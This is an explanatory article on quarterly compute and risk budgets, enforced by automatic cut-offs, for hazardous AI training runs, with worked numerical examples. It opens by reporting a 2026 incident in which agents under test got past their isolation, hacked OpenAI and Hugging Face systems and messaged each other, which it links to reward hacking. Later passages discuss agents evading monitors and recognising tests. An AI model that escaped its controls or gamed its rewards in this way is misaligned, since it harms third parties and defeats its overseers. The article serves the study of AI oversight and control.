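# Budget limits and automatic enforcement for compute use in risky AI training runs

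## What a budget for risky AI training is

A budget for risky AI training limits the total computation, or the total estimated risk, that a developer's most hazardous training runs can use over a set period, such as three months. Each run uses up part of the budget. With automatic enforcement, a machine stops a run once the budget is gone, even if no one is available to make the decision. Both ideas apply to models that the company has not yet released to customers.

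### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. The models ran as agents, which means they could act on a computer by themselves over many steps, and OpenAI had set up controls to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got past those controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, then into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No human had directed them to do this, and they did it mostly to get answers to the test.

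Most of the activity came from a research prototype. In an update to its first disclosure of the incident, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had never intended to release this model and had since deactivated it. A rule that applies only when a company releases a model would therefore not have covered it.

The damage was modest. The agents obtained some private data and credentials, and OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the rival developer Anthropic, grants that nobody was hurt but argues that a more capable group of agents, equally misaligned, could have caused a catastrophe. He adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. California has since sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general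 counts the incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". The case for limits inside the laboratory doesn't depend on that allegation or on Amodei's forecast, because an unreleased model harmed a third party.

The attack took place during an evaluation, so a limit on training compute would not have cut it short. But OpenAI traced the behaviour to training runs in May and June, when agents had already found ways to reach the internet and message one another, although many of the environments in those runs allowed neither. During one of the runs that fed into the prototype, unauthorised messaging and attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more frequent. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several such signals and failed to act on them.

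Nearly all of this history comes from OpenAI's own account. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the training runs of May and June.

### Compute, pretraining and reinforcement learning

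Compute is the amount of calculation a job uses. Its usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Large training runs need so many that people write the totals as powers of ten, such as 10²⁴ (a one followed by 24 zeros). FLOP per second measures speed, and multiplying it by the number of seconds gives the total FLOP. Some developers instead count chip-hours (one chip working for one hour). Chip-hours are easy to read off a cluster's schedule, but they are a less precise measure of the work done because chips differ in speed.

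Developers train a large model in stages. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the model predicts the next piece of a text from a fixed collection. A program compares the prediction with the actual next piece and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make a better prediction more likely. The program then discards the prediction without any computer acting on it.

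In a later reinforcement learning (RL) run, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more common. If the developer wants the model to work as an agent, the model uses tools in its attempts, such as by writing code that a machine executes, opening files or calling other programs. Generating the attempts and adjusting the weights both use compute.

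Tool-using RL runs look more hazardous than text prediction because a bad action in an RL run happens on a real computer that may connect to other computers, whereas a bad guess in pretraining only slightly reduces accuracy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists frontier RL runs among the company's highest-risk work, along with internal use of its newest models, because both can combine advanced capabilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. The model is also unfinished during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that alignment, the degree to which a model behaves as its makers intend, is less certain at that stage, so the company relies more heavily on isolation and monitoring.

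An agent that earns a high score by cheating will cheat more often after the next adjustment, a pattern known as reward hacking. OpenAI found that one of the runs behind the July prototype had reinforced attempts to search for hidden files and test the limits of the available tools. The company thinks this may have contributed to the prototype's later behavior.

Some evidence suggests that danger grows with the amount of computation an agent can use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that models built to work for long periods have more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and that the company paused internal access to one such model after seeing failures that its tests had missed. In the July evaluations, some agents also turned to riskier strategies as they put more reasoning into a task. Many were stuck on problems that may have had no solution: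 OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. This evidence concerns the compute that models use while working, which is only part of what an RL run consumes. It is a reason to count compute, but it is far from enough to establish a formula linking FLOP to harm.

Pretraining also carries risk. It supplies much of the knowledge that a later RL run uses, and Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) warned in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that frontier models display new capabilities that their developers often did not foresee. But most of that danger comes later, when someone gives the model tools or steals a copy. A developer that can closely watch only some of its runs has good reason to start with those in which the model acts.

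### A laboratory with three runs

A hypothetical laboratory plans three tool-using RL runs in one quarter, on a cluster that sustains 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second after losses to idle and broken chips. 100,000 chips would supply that speed if each sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Each run's duration is its compute divided by the cluster's speed.

| Run | Compute (FLOP) | Time on the whole cluster |
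|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 10²⁴ | 50,000 seconds, about 14 hours |
| B | 3 × 10²⁴ | 75,000 seconds, about 21 hours |
| C | 5 × 10²⁴ | 125,000 seconds, about 35 hours |
| Total | 10 × 10²⁴ | 250,000 seconds, about 69 hours |

Real runs would take longer, since agents spend time waiting for their tools to respond and a laboratory seldom uses its whole cluster for one job. But their duration matters less than the share of the cluster's capacity they use. In a 90-day quarter this cluster can deliver about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the three runs together need roughly 3% of that. The laboratory could do 31 times as much hazardous training before it ran out of machine time, so any useful limit on this class of work has to come from a rule rather than from the hardware.

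### Threshold, cap, budget, interlock and pause

Five kinds of rule or device are easy to confuse because each can involve a number and each can lead to a training run being stopped. The figures in the last column below are illustrations, not recommendations.

| Term | What it is | What happens when a run reaches the level | In the example laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A level that triggers a duty | The developer must notify someone or carry out tests, and the run may continue | With a threshold of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP per run, only run C triggers tests, after about 28 hours |
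| Cap | A level that no run may pass without new permission | The run stops unless someone with authority lets it go further | With a cap of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP per run, run C stops with 10²⁴ FLOP still to do |
| Budget | An allowance for a class of runs over a period | No run in the class may use more until the next period begins or someone raises the allowance | With 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the quarter, A and B finish and C stops three-fifths of the way through |
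| Interlock | A device or program that stops an activity, or refuses to let it start, unless set conditions hold | It cuts the run off without waiting for a human decision | The cluster's software refuses run C any more work once the meter reads 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Pause | A decision to stop work for a time | A pause needs no level; people stop the runs and people restart them | Managers halt all three runs for two weeks |

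The Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI preparedness framework* describes a threshold in OpenAI's first safety framework. The company would test for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective compute doubled. (Effective compute is compute adjusted for better algorithms, so that equal amounts give roughly equal capability.) Under such a rule, a doubling triggers tests, and only a bad result could stop the training.

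A cap on the size of each run does not limit total compute. If the example laboratory may not exceed 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in any one run, it can finish A, B and C, and then another ten runs of the same size. A budget limits the sum of all runs, so their order matters. With a budget of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the laboratory can complete A and B and part of C, or it can run C first, then B, and never start A. A sensible developer decides the order before the quarter starts, to avoid arguments over a half-finished run.

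A pause limits the time available for training. The three runs need about three days of a 90-day quarter, so the laboratory could stop for two weeks, restart and still do every operation it had planned. The pause would not by itself reduce the amount of hazardous training in the quarter, though it may be well worth having if engineers use it to repair the cluster's isolation.

Interlocks can also enforce rules that don't involve compute. An interlock may act when a budget is spent, or in response to a danger signal such as a connection to the internet, even if most of the budget remains. A budget can also exist without an interlock, for example as a figure in a spreadsheet that a manager checks on Fridays. Run C takes about a day and a half at the cluster's full speed, so the manager could easily learn of an overspend only after the run had ended.

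It is debatable whether the allowance should count compute at all, because compute doesn't measure harm. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the company added the instructions and control software that it uses in ChatGPT. That is one result on one evaluation, but it suggests that two jobs of equal size can differ enormously in danger. A risk budget tries to allow for this by counting each run's estimated probability of harm against the budget. As long as the probabilities are small, this is roughly the run's compute multiplied by a hazard rate, the estimated probability of a defined harm per unit of compute. If runs A and C had the same hazard rate, C would use two and a half times as much of the budget as A. If better safeguards cut C's rate to a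 hundredth, C would use a fortieth as much as A, despite being the larger run. A risk budget is harder to apply than a simple count of FLOP, which anyone can make, because somebody has to estimate the hazard rate.

### What developers have published

Several of these measures appear in the public record up to late November 2026, and pauses are the most visible. OpenAI halted RL training on its latest models for two weeks in the summer, the first time it had paused any part of development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It stopped frontier training again in September and restarted on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, as Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports. Anthropic had promised to pause if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control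 them, but it rolled back the promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI has also published an alert rule, under which staff should pause an activity if they cannot dismiss a severe alarm within 30 minutes. Other conditions apply before work proceeds. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. A cruder condition is a waiting period, which sets a minimum time before the next step. Shevlane and colleagues suggested in 2023 that industry standards or regulation could set one for testing before release. They also thought that worrying test results should delay a planned run or pause one in progress, and they advised developers to keep other useful jobs ready for the idle machines. That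 advice would suit a budget too, since stopping a run would then waste less computing time.

Interlocks now exist too. In November 2026 OpenAI described a system that can cut off a research job's access to model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. OpenAI's *Control Room* adds that output also stops if the system itself fails. Monitoring software can send the stop instruction (Raj, *Stopped in 35 secs*, 2026). OpenAI's training jobs also stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). Both stops are triggered by a sign of danger or a decision that something is wrong, and neither account mentions stopping a job because it has used up a set amount of compute.

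No developer appears to have published a numerical budget for hazardous training that is enforced by an automatic cut-off. A company might keep one privately, so the lack of published examples is weak evidence about internal practice, but outsiders have no working example to examine. Amodei's essay proposes something similar, that companies in democratic countries agree to limit the rate of unchecked AI progress, which he says would need government support. A quarterly allowance is one form that such a limit could take.

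Control Room already checks whether a job is still authorised when the job requests output from a model, so keeping a running total for each job looks like a fairly small addition. The total would be incomplete, however. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the underlying research process may continue after it loses access to the model, and a meter on model requests would also miss the compute used to adjust the weights.

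## What a budget can count: operations, capability, time or probability of harm

A meter on requests to a model records only part of the work in a training run. The share it records depends on how the run divides its work between producing attempts and learning from them. Two rough formulas are enough to estimate that share.

### Operations

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, a computer performs about one multiplication and one addition for each of the model's parameters (another name for its weights). That comes to 2 FLOP per parameter. To learn from the token, the computer must also work out how each parameter should change, which takes about 4 more. The usual estimate for pretraining is therefore:

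FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 100 billion (10¹¹) parameters that trains on 10 trillion (10¹³) tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

In an RL run, the model first generates the text it will learn from, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. Training then takes a further 6 FLOP per parameter for each token it uses. Suppose the same model makes 50 million attempts at its tasks, each 50,000 tokens long, for a total of 2.5 × 10¹² tokens. Generating them takes 5 × 10²³ FLOP and training on them takes 1.5 × 10²⁴. The total is 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the size of run A in the example laboratory. A meter on model requests would record only the generation, which is a quarter of the total.

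Both formulas are approximate. Many models send each token through only some of their parameters, so only the active ones count. Very long attempts take extra compute because the model has to refer back to more text. A training program may also discard attempts that would teach the model little. If it discarded half of them here, the total would fall to 1.25 × 10²⁴. A developer can calculate the compute for a pretraining run almost exactly before it starts, because they choose the number of parameters and tokens. Forecasts for RL are less precise because nobody knows in advance how long the model's attempts will become.

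*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the case for counting operations in regulation, and most of its reasons also apply inside a company. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, and an outsider such as a cloud provider can check the figure without learning the company's secrets. Cheating is hard because using less compute usually produces a weaker model. Compute also has some connection with danger. Scaling-law studies have found that pretraining with more compute lowers a model's prediction error, and models with lower error tend to be more capable.

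Each step in that chain is imprecise, however. Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and "an even cruder proxy" for the risk of large-scale harm, because some large models pose little danger and some small ones could pose a lot. They would use compute as a first filter to select models for closer study, then choose each model's safeguards based on the results.

Heim and Koessler would also count only pretraining compute. When they wrote, later training usually took around 1% as much compute as pretraining, and 14% in the largest case they knew of. Developers also repeat later training many times on the same model, which makes it tedious to track. Counting only pretraining suits a regulator who wants one stable number per model, but it would be a poor rule for a budget on tool-using RL because it would leave out every run the budget is meant to limit. Heim and Koessler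 also cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can raise capability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

### Better algorithms and effective compute

A fixed cap on operations allows more capability as training methods improve. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, after two years 10²⁶ FLOP will achieve what once took 9 × 10²⁶. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying the actual number of operations by the gain in efficiency since some base date. To hold effective compute at 10²⁶ under the same assumption, a laboratory would have to lower its cap on actual operations to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years.

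Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. This is an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. At that rate, a fixed compute cap would loosen by a factor of about 8 over two years, with a range of 3 to 28. Their data ended in 2023 and covered only pretraining, so the estimate is a weak guide to the present.

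Efficiency now seems to matter a great deal. In a personal comment quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a METR staff member thinks that efficiency gains account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, many of them far less, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A cap of 10²⁶ operations per run, which might have looked strict in 2023, would have stopped none of these models, some of which advanced the frontier. It is unclear how much of this is due to better algorithms and how much to a shift of effort from pretraining to RL.

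To measure the gain, engineers can train small models with the old and new methods and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same score. But the result depends on which score they choose, and some improvements help only at large scale. Heim and Koessler list effective compute among the measures that track risk better than raw compute but are much harder to obtain. To limit this work, a company could revise its multiplier once a quarter, so that its machines only need to count FLOP between revisions.

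### Capability, measured by perplexity

Effective compute estimates what a model can do from what went into training it. A limit could instead apply to a measurement of the model itself. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen.

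Suppose a model assigned probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens of a text. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average, 1.39, is the model's loss, or log-perplexity. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0.

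The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports OpenAI's published losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI began to get answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics after it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose from 37% to 47% as the loss fell from 0.99 to 0.76. Pachocki expects more new capabilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.7, but he doesn't know what they will be and admits that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

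He proposes that developers agree on a limit, using perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross it until they reach some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. In a later statement, OpenAI called perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and said that the conditions for passing the first threshold should concern how well people can monitor the models. The Spanish-language news site Diario TI points out that OpenAI didn't specify in the statement where the first limit should lie, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

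*OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports several weaknesses of perplexity that Pachocki himself lists. Developers train and test on different data. Perplexity doesn't translate directly into success at particular tasks, and nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach. Reasoning at length before answering makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity.

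Laboratories use different test data, but this is probably fixable. OpenAI tests on its own private code, so outsiders can't reproduce its figures, and Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves are comparable only in shape. Two laboratories may also divide the same text into tokens differently. If two models give a passage the same probability, with a negative logarithm of 100, the one that splits it into 100 tokens has a loss of 1.0 and the one that splits it into 80 has a loss of 1.25. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens removes that difference. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that a third party could easily make a shared test set. Microsoft has already tried something similar, if HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開*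 (2026) is right that it tested one of its own models on OpenAI's data and got 0.819.

The missing credit for reasoning is far more serious. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. He compared OpenAI's published losses with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives these figures for four OpenAI models:

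| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the most capable of the four. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

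Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening its model. In a crude example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never writes the letter Z would assign zero probability to any token containing one. Its perplexity would then be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that trick but might miss a subtler one. It may also be unclear what counts as a trick, for instance if a company has an honest reason to train its model on something other than predicting the next token.

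The third objection is the most relevant to hazardous training. Kaplan expects that if developers limit only pretraining, they will put more effort into RL, where he thinks the risk of misalignment may be greater. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of RL environments, and that the company has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. In the example laboratory, runs A, B and C all start from a model that has finished pretraining, so none of them would count against a limit on pretraining loss.

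Larsen and colleagues would still like developers to adopt Pachocki's limit. They see its gaps as a reason to add other measures rather than to reject it, and they expect a common standard to improve once it exists. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them while the limit held, and that a thief or a company that broke the agreement could then use all of them at once.

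Alongside loss, Kaplan would track how capable the model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures relate more directly to the danger, but a developer can measure the first two only once it has a model to test. Heim and Koessler ruled out capability tests as a first filter for that reason. Adding capability scores together is also meaningless. If three runs each raise a model from 140 to 145, the laboratory just has three models at 145. A capability score can therefore serve as a threshold or a cap, but not as a quantity that a budget totals over a quarter.

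### Waiting periods

Days are much easier to count. In November 2026 Anthropic announced a trial rule for models that advance the frontier. For 14 days after such a model finishes training, the company will not use it in research meant to make later models more capable, but may use it for security and safety research after confirming that internal use is safe. According to the Japanese news site マイナビニュース, the wait gives human researchers time to study the new model. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait longer, "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*), and a qualified agency could extend that period substantially.

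The purpose is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build a better one. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the chain reaction. Two attempts to estimate the effect suggest that it would be modest:

| Wait | Lifland: delay to full automation of AI research | Lifland: delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Gould and Bostock: delay to superintelligence |
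|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that research would continue during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. They contrast their result with the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing might provide. The two estimates are not independent, since both rely on a simulation by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group to which Lifland belongs. Lifland stresses that his figures are medians of very wide distributions and calls it a generous assumption that the wait would apply to every small improvement in a model. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company that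 improved its models in small steps might seldom have to wait.

Delays of the same length can also have very different effects. Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks while smaller-scale research continues. In Lifland's simulation, this postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, much less than a 14-day wait after every new model would. He thinks the simulation slightly understates the effect.

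A wait does little to prevent accidents during training, because it starts when training ends. The example laboratory could finish run A and then train B and C during the 14-day wait. Giving each run an allowance of hours would not help much either. With twice as many chips, run C would finish in about 17 hours instead of 35, but the agents would take just as many actions.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, notes that Anthropic itself decides which work the rule covers as capability research and which it exempts as safety research. This is a fair complaint, since the same experiment can often serve both purposes. A company could reduce the problem by having an outside evaluator review each exemption.

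### Compute limits or capability limits

Amodei wants the law to regulate models by capability rather than cap compute. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds and block the training or use of any model that passes one without a matching improvement in safety, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, which adds that he proposes no values for the thresholds. He seems to object to limits on inputs because companies can find ways around them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that he conceded in his September essay that such limits may be "gameable". Compute is an input, and better algorithms let a company get more capability from the same amount, even if it isn't trying to evade the limit.

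His preference also fits the view of risk in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which argues that the danger of building AI depends on how carefully people train, test and restrain their models, and is not a fixed chance of disaster like a roll of the dice. A pure compute cap treats careful and careless developers alike, whereas a capability threshold that a company may pass once its safeguards are good enough gives it a reason to improve them.

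Lifland disagrees and prefers caps on the compute that companies devote to AI research and development. Amodei's approach requires someone to judge whether safeguards have kept up with capability, and Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is too weak to prevent disputes over that judgment. He still agrees that governments should be able to block dangerous models, because he trusts companies even less than governments to weigh the public's interest against their own. Larsen and colleagues note that caps on research compute also have a backlog problem, since a company could later move its machines back to capability research and make a sudden burst of progress.

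Much of this disagreement is about measurement. A capability limit would be better if evaluators could reliably tell how capable a model was and whether its safeguards matched that capability, because it would restrict what people worry about. At present they often can't, especially during training. A FLOP count is available throughout a run, and the main room for dispute is over which runs belong in the budget. A team could relabel a hazardous run as an ordinary one, so a company needs a written definition of which runs the budget covers before it starts counting.

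For an internal budget on RL runs, compute looks like a better measure than capability for now. The main objection to compute is that improving algorithms get more capability from the same amount, but this happens over months, and a company can revise a quarterly allowance to keep pace. A faulty capability test, by contrast, could let a dangerous run through immediately.

### Probability of harm

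All of these units stand in for the probability that a run will cause serious harm. A risk budget gives credit for good safeguards and also puts very different activities on one scale. When the probabilities are small, adding them gives nearly the right total. Suppose the example laboratory estimates a 0.05% chance of a serious break-out for every 10²⁴ FLOP of hazardous training. Run A then carries a risk of 0.1%, run B 0.15% and run C 0.25%, which add up to 0.5%. If the runs are independent, the exact chance of at least one break-out is 1 − (0.999 × 0.9985 × 0.9975), or 0.499%. If the runs share a weakness and tend to fail together, that chance is lower, so the sum is an upper bound. The bound is only as reliable as the three estimates, however, and a shared weakness that nobody has noticed could make all of them wrong.

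The 0.05% is hard to estimate. By a standard statistical rule, if an event has not occurred in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/n. To support a figure of 0.1% for run A from experience alone, the laboratory would need about 3,000 comparable runs without a break-out, and it does three a quarter. Run A contains 50 million attempts, but they are far from independent, because they all share one cluster and one model that changes as it trains. In the July incident, the agents even exchanged messages.

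The laboratory must therefore rely on tests, near misses and expert judgment. Tests can mislead badly when conditions change, as the hundredfold drop in OpenAI's infrastructure test suggests. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising when they are being tested or trained, which would make a low rate in a test less reassuring. Some harms also depend on factors outside the laboratory. Heim and Koessler mention the number and skill of malicious actors, and how well society can cope with an attack. They too consider risk estimates a better guide than compute, but much harder to obtain.

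Incentives make this worse. A team with a fixed risk allowance can train twice as much if it halves its estimated hazard rate. Some teams will lower the estimate by improving isolation, but others will be tempted to use more optimistic assumptions. The people who want a run should therefore not estimate its hazard rate.

### Choosing a unit

Operations are the most practical unit for an automatic cut-off, because a machine can count them during a run without human judgment. Capability scores are better for deciding which models belong in the hazardous class and when an old estimate of their danger no longer applies. Waiting periods are useful between finishing a model and using it to build the next one, when people need time to study it. Probability of harm is the right unit for comparing runs with different safeguards and for deciding how much hazardous training to allow, even if the estimates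 are rough.

A laboratory can set its budget as a probability of harm and enforce it by counting operations. Before the quarter starts, people estimate a hazard rate for each type of run and use it to convert the allowed probability of harm into FLOP. During the quarter, the machines count only FLOP. If a model passes a capability threshold before the quarter ends, its runs stop until someone has made a new estimate.

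## How large the budget should be

The budget in FLOP is the tolerated probability of harm divided by the hazard rate per FLOP. It is harder to decide what counts as harm, choose what probability of it to accept, and estimate the hazard rate.

### Defining the harm

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung drew on risk limits in aviation, shipping, nuclear power and other industries to suggest how AI companies could set their own. Before choosing a number, a company has to specify which harms the limit covers, over what period, in what places and through which causes. The example laboratory might define a serious break-out as one in which an agent in training takes control of computers outside the company and causes at least $10 million of damage within 12 months. The July attack on Hugging Face, which did modest damage, might not count. The laboratory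 could include such cases by lowering the damage threshold, but would then have to accept a higher probability of a serious break-out.

Koessler and colleagues think a 12-month period would suit a company's yearly planning, though it would miss a biological weapon that took several years to develop. The area covered may need to be the whole world, since a cyberattack can reach any connected system. They also give the example of counting only the direct effects of building or using a model, which leaves out harm to workers displaced by AI.

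Some harms, such as ordinary cybercrime, would happen without the company's models. For these, the limit should usually cover only the increase that AI causes, measured in absolute numbers, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But if every company's baseline includes the danger it assumes its rivals will create anyway, every company can justify being reckless. A model's escape from the company's own cluster is easier to budget for, since it would not happen if the company did no training.

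### Choosing the tolerance

Suppose the laboratory accepts a 10⁻³ (one in a thousand) chance of a serious break-out each quarter, or about 0.4% a year. Whether that is strict depends on the harm. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ a year across industries and countries. The British regulator considered 10⁻⁴ a year unacceptable for the transport of dangerous substances. The laboratory's tolerance is 40 times higher than that, which would be very hard to defend for a harm on this scale but might be reasonable for $10 million of damage and no deaths.

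Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. Some based theirs on risks that people already accept, such as those of driving, and a few weighed costs against benefits. Koessler and colleagues suspect that AI will need the last approach, because perhaps no other industry offers comparable benefits. The calculation is difficult because company revenue, which shipping regulators used to estimate benefits, would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery.

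A developer also has an interest in a generous tolerance, since it collects the revenue while outsiders bear much of the harm. This supports Koessler and colleagues' view that regulators are the most legitimate people to set the number. A regulator could also consider the combined risk across the industry. If ten developers each accepted a 10⁻³ chance of a serious break-out per quarter, the chance of at least one somewhere would be about 4% a year.

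The company also has to divide the tolerance among its own activities. American rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator later replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which is about the same total. By the same logic, a laboratory that tolerates 10⁻³ for all of its internal work can't give the whole amount to RL training. The July attack happened during an evaluation, so evaluations need a share. The example below assumes that training gets the full 10⁻³; if it got half, the allowance would also halve.

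### From tolerance to FLOP

One way to estimate a hazard rate is to break the accident into stages. The laboratory might start with these figures, which are invented:

- Agents make one serious attempt to escape per 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, or 0.02 attempts per 10²³ FLOP.
- One attempt in 50 gets through the cluster's isolation.
- Of those that get through, staff and monitoring software fail to stop one in 20 before it does serious damage.

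Multiplying the three gives 0.02 × 1/50 × 1/20, or 2 × 10⁻⁵ per 10²³ FLOP. (The earlier example of adding up risks used a higher rate, equal to 5 × 10⁻⁵ in these units.) The allowance follows:

Allowance = tolerance ÷ hazard rate = 10⁻³ ÷ (2 × 10⁻⁵ per 10²³ FLOP) = 50 × 10²³ = 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Run A needs 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and run B needs 3 × 10²⁴, so together they use the allowance exactly. Run C, at 5 × 10²⁴, doesn't fit unless the laboratory gives up both of the others. The result is very sensitive to the hazard rate:

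| Case | Hazard rate per 10²³ FLOP | Allowance (FLOP) | What fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10²⁴ | A and B, or C alone |
| Better safeguards halve the rate | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 × 10²⁴ | A, B and C |
| The true rate is ten times higher | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.5 × 10²⁴ | A quarter of run A |
| Average over uncertain estimates | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | About five-sixths of run A |

The estimated hazard rate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The one-in-20 figure might come from tests in which staff staged ordinary break-ins, but an agent skilled enough to defeat the isolation may also be good at hiding from the monitors. If half of such agents went on to do serious damage, rather than one in 20, the hazard rate would be ten times higher than the estimate. Runs A and B would then carry a 1% risk instead of 0.1%. The laboratory might not find out for years, because at 1%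 a quarter it would have an 82% chance of seeing no serious break-out in five years.

The last row of the table allows for this kind of doubt. Suppose the laboratory's experts give a 50% chance that the central estimate is right, a 25% chance that the true rate is ten times lower and a 25% chance that it is ten times higher. The weighted average is 6 × 10⁻⁵, three times the central estimate, and most of it comes from the worst case. The average is the right figure to divide by because it gives the overall probability of harm. Dividing by the central estimate would allow three times too much compute.

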